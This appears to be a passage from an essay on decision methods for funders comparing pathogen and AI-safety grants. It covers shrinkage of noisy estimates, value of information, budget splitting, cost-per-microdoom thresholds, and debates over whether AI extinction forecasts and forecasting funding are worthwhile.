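> corrected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)
>
> w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Noise is the typical size of the estimate's random error, and variance is the standard deviation squared. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 with noise of 1 gets a weight of 1/2 and shrinks to 1.0. An estimate of 20 with noise of 10 gets a weight of 1/101 and shrinks to about 0.2. The second estimate was ten times as high as the first, but after the correction the first is about five times as high as the second. If both had the same noise, the correction would have shrunk them by the same factor and kept their order.

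The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is above about 3.2, the second option is better even after the correction. The prior's shape matters too, because a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true effect of 20 practically impossible. If the funder thinks that one grant in 20 comes from a group whose effects have a standard deviation of 20, the second estimate shrinks only to 1.8, while the first stays near 1.0. A funder who believes that a few grants produce most of the benefit should discount high estimates much less than the simple formula does.

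Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so when people use the same data to pick a winner and to judge it. They propose a less sensitive method for companies that run large-scale online experiments. Such companies can base a prior on earlier results, but nobody has measured the results of grants to reduce existential risk.

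A partial substitute is to learn the prior from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis, as did a similar paper a year later, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The 18 AI safety proposals in the previous section had an average gain of about 14 percentage points, and the highest was 31. If the estimated gains had a standard deviation of 8 points and the typical error was 5, the true gains would have a variance of about 64 − 25 = 39. The weight would be 39/64, or 0.61, and the highest gain would shrink to about 24 points. Two areas provide too little data to estimate the spread this way.

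*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among options in randomised experiments, argues that the best correction depends on the decision maker's objective. A funder who has to spend the money on A or B only needs to know which is better, but one who could also keep the money needs to know how much the option ranked first would achieve.

### How much weight a distant forecast deserves

If noise grows with the forecast horizon, the same formula gives less weight to forecasts of later effects. Bernard measured this growth for Rethink Priorities by testing the surrogate index on eight trials in development economics, with horizons of one to 20 years. To avoid mixing easy and hard questions, he looked at how the error changed within each question. For example, he predicted the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data and then from six.

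The average squared error grew by 0.0009 a year, in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Bernard set the prior's variance at 0.054, the variance of the true effects in the trials, and assumed that noise would keep growing at the same rate:

> weight after t years = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

The weight falls to 10 percent after 561 years and to 1 percent after 6,168. For 2100, 74 years away, it is still about 45 percent, or 11 percent under Bernard's fastest linear rate. When he let the growth speed up or slow down over time, the time the weight took to fall to 10 percent ranged from 68 to 13,276 years.

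The growth of 0.0009 had a standard error of 0.0011, so the data are compatible with no growth. Trials with long follow-ups may also be unusually predictable, because researchers may be more eager to revisit programmes whose early effects were large. Bernard also held the prior's variance constant, although people may be less sure about distant effects even before they see a forecast. If the prior's variance grew as fast as the noise, the weight would not fall.

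The larger problem for existential risk is that Bernard's model assumes a forecast with a horizon of zero has no error. A forecast of how a grant will affect extinction risk next year is already very noisy, because nobody can observe the effect over any horizon. The study therefore gives little reason to trust a forecast about 2100, but some reason to think that distance is not the only cause of its unreliability. If A and B both act on the same period, reducing the weight of both forecasts equally does not change their order.

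### When to pay for more information

A funder who is unsure can pay to find out more before deciding. Suppose A averts 10 microdooms or none, with equal probability, and B averts 4. A averts 5 on average, so a funder who must choose now should choose A. One who could learn A's value first would choose A when it averts 10 and B otherwise:

> 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 microdooms

The information is worth 7 − 5 = 2 microdooms. If effects are proportional to money, the funder could spend almost 2.9 million of the 10 million dollars on getting this information and still do at least as well as by choosing A without it.

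Real studies are less reliable. If a study has an 80 percent chance of correctly showing whether A works, A averts 8 microdooms on average after a positive result and 2 after a negative one. The funder would switch to B after a negative result, and so would avert 8 or 4 with equal probability. The average is 6, which makes the study worth 1 microdoom. If the study has only a 60 percent chance of being right, it is worth nothing, because A still averts 4 on average after a negative result, the same as B.

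More information is also worth little when the choice is already clear. *Cost-effectiveness of linezolid to ventilator-associated pneumonia in Colombia* gives one drug a 99 percent chance of being the most cost-effective. Removing all uncertainty would be worth only about $2.22 per patient, and the researchers concluded that further study of the model's inputs was not worthwhile.

No study can show how many microdooms area A averts, so a funder has to study the links in the chain instead. A pilot could show whether a detection method works, or a survey whether hospitals would adopt it. The best link to study is the one where findings are most likely to reverse the ranking, even if another link is more uncertain.

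### When to split the money

Diminishing returns are the simplest reason to fund both areas. Suppose the first 5 million dollars would avert 6 microdooms in A or 4 in B, and the next 5 million would avert 2 more in A or 1 more in B. Giving all 10 million to A would avert 8 microdooms, giving it all to B would avert 5, and splitting it equally would avert 10. But returns have to diminish quickly to justify splitting a single grant. In the earlier comparison based on past spending, where A had already received a billion dollars, each extra dollar would do more good in A than in B until A had received about 2 billion more, so a donor with 10 million should give all of it to A.

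Disagreement between credible panels is a weaker reason. In this table, the funder trusts both panels equally:

| | All to A | All to B | Half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdooms averted if panel 1 is right | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Microdooms averted if panel 2 is right | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4 | 4.75 |

Giving all the money to A averts the most microdooms on average. Splitting it averts 0.75 fewer on average, but at least 3.5 whichever panel is right. Splitting makes sense for a funder willing to give up some expected benefit to avoid a large mistake. A funder who wants to minimize the largest possible loss from a wrong choice would give about 62 percent to A.

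A third reason is to learn from a first grant. In the example where A averts 10 microdooms or none, the funder could give A 2 million dollars and see whether it works. If it does, A gets the other 8 million and averts 10 microdooms. If it doesn't, B gets the 8 million and averts 3.2. The average is 6.6, compared with 5 for giving everything to A at once. This works only if the first grant is large enough to show a result and the danger is far enough away for the funder to wait. For long-range work, *When Decay Meets Stakes* similarly proposes testing ideas with scored forecasts of near-term proxies and keeping long-run commitments reversible until the ideas pass.

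### What a reduction in risk is worth

After ranking A and B, the funder still has to decide whether the better one is worth the money. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament (XPT) to estimate what governments should pay. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 3.85 percent, which implies about 37 million expected deaths, including 1.4 million in the United States. Lowering that risk by 1 percent in relative terms would save about 14,000 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, this is worth $98 billion, or about $44 billion after discounting at 3 percent a year.

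Even fairly low forecasts can justify spending large sums if projects exist that lower the risk at that price. The analyst called the post a personal view and had not checked the workings. Some assumptions make the result too low, namely that every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity and that all the deaths occur at the end of the period, when discounting is heaviest.

The value placed on a life matters more. The same 1 percent reduction is worth $1.1 trillion if a life anywhere in the world is valued at $7 million. But a commenter pointed out that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $5,000, and at that price the reduction is worth only about $0.8 billion. A government should use $7 million if it would pay that much to save a citizen's life by other means, while a philanthropist who could give to malaria prevention instead should use $5,000.

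Sempere reviewed ten ways to set a spending threshold for existential risk. He rules out randomised trials as impossible, rejects scoring rubrics, and advises against relying on other funders' choices, since funders who defer to one another may leave a good project unfunded. He recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers or policy work, and looking for thresholds that settle clear cases. He proposes three, which come to these costs per microdoom:

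| Threshold | Cost per microdoom | Basis | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | $54,000 | All the money available for existential risk, $3 to $15 billion, eliminates a total risk of 7 to 30 percent | Fund eagerly if the project costs less |
| AI safety research | $270,000 (median) | The AI safety community's estimated effect and cost | Fund if the project costs less |
| Upper limit | $30 million | Between 10 and 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years and eliminate a certain catastrophe | Reject if the project costs more |

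Funders can safely treat the ambitious threshold as a minimum. If they pay for the cheapest reductions in risk first, the last one they can afford will cost more than the average, so they can fund anything that costs less than the average. The upper limit is less firm because Sempere derives it from what all of humanity could do, and concedes that it doesn't strictly bind a small donor.

In the first table of outcomes, A averted 11 microdooms and B averted 20 for $10 million each, which is about $910,000 and $500,000 per microdoom. Both costs are far below the upper limit but above the median for AI safety research, so the funder should look for a third option before funding either. Sempere's estimate for AI safety research is too uncertain to rule out A or B.

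### The case against using such numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. They reposted the essay in October 2026, writing in a new preface that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

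They argue that a government can legitimately restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, only if it gives them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A probability can provide that justification only if it comes from a sound method, and they consider three candidate methods.

The first is past experience. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but think that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, likewise argues that a trend in deaths from present AI systems would be weak evidence about the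 future systems people worry about.

Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

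One argument against relying on a forecaster's track record is that no record can show skill at forecasting rare disasters. The supporting calculation compares two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1 percent. In this example, an organiser would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score.

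That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions obscures the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. An organiser could therefore test whether people overestimate rare events in general. The first objection would still apply, because none of those thousand events would closely resemble extinction from AI.

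Narayanan and Kapoor also think the forecasts are probably too high, for two reasons. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. The logarithmic score also penalizes a low forecast much more when the event happens than it penalizes a high forecast when the event doesn't, so uncertain forecasters will choose a number near the top of their range. The first reason is plausible. The second matters less to a funder, because a funder needs the forecaster's average to calculate an expected reduction. As they acknowledge in a note, the score rewards reporting that average, which is about 0.5 percent for a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 percent.

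Their last premise is that if extinction is almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify any sacrifice, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should help in that case too.

The essay explicitly accepts that forecasts may help private decision makers, which include foundations, and a research grant restricts nobody's freedom. But the objections about past experience, theory and skill apply to anyone who relies on the number. Another reader raised a problem more relevant to the funder. Companies make their AI systems controllable because customers want that, so nobody can say what the risk would be "without safety work". The baseline on the specification sheet avoids this problem because it assumes only that this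 funder keeps this sum.

### Does forecasting deserve the money?

A separate dispute is whether forecasts are useful enough to pay for. In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that funders linked to effective altruism had spent nearly 100 million dollars on forecasting, but he could not identify any clearly better decisions that resulted. Work on other causes they support has gotten hens out of cages and prevented deaths from malaria. He thinks forecasting survives because the community enjoys it.

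Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and so has a stake in the answer, replied that much of its influence is confidential. He said its work had informed US national security officials and AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models. In one public example, the 2022 tournament helped inspire a call for proposals on better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Rosenberg compares the institute to think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to trace. He also admits that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that fitting conditional forecasts to decision makers' needs remains hard.

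Others took positions in between. Someone from the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, but thought too little had gone to helping institutions use forecasts. A staff member at the charity Founders Pledge knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65 percent than on one of 63 percent, and saw more value in the process of forecasting, which makes people ask clear questions and discuss their disagreements openly.

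Confidential successes can't persuade outsiders, and a list of citations doesn't show that decisions improved. A randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which one commenter was planning, would be much better evidence. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes key forecasting grants through other funds.

A panel can be worth its cost for a single funding decision even if it rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a funder is about to give $10 million to an area where it would avert 5 microdooms, when the same money would avert 10 in another area. A panel that costs $200,000 takes 2 percent of the budget, so it is worth paying for if it has a little more than a 2 percent chance of moving the funder to the better area. That figure is the net chance, after subtracting the chance that a panel moves a funder from the better area to the worse one. A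 panel that is equally likely to do either is not worth its cost.

### When errors cancel

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections barely weaken a comparison of two AI safety grants. Exaggerating the risk from AI would inflate the estimates for both grants by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. The Pascal problem also goes away, since the badness of extinction multiplies both estimates.

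The ratio of two grants' estimated risk reductions is more accurate than either estimate only if the estimates share much of their error. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten for reasons common to both grants, and by a further factor of two for reasons specific to that grant. The common error cancels, so the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all the errors were independent, the ratio would typically be wrong by a factor of about 30, which is worse than either estimate alone.

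Areas A and B are closer to the second case, because the probability of an AI catastrophe affects B far more than A. In an earlier example, A would remove 10 percent of a 0.1 percent risk of extinction from pathogens, and B would remove 1 percent of the risk from AI. The two reductions are equal if the risk from AI is 1 percent, so the funder only has to decide whether it is higher or lower than that. The median expert in the 2022 tournament put it at 3 percent, which favours B, but the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, which favours A.

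However, the comparison with the superforecasters' figure is unfair to B because it uses their low forecast for AI but not their low forecast for pathogens. Their forecasts of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.012 percent. With the superforecasters' figures for both risks, A lowers the risk of extinction by 0.0012 percentage points and B by 0.0038, about three times as much. If superforecasters underestimate all unusual dangers by the same factor, this ratio stays the same. If they underestimate only the danger from AI, B's lead is even larger.
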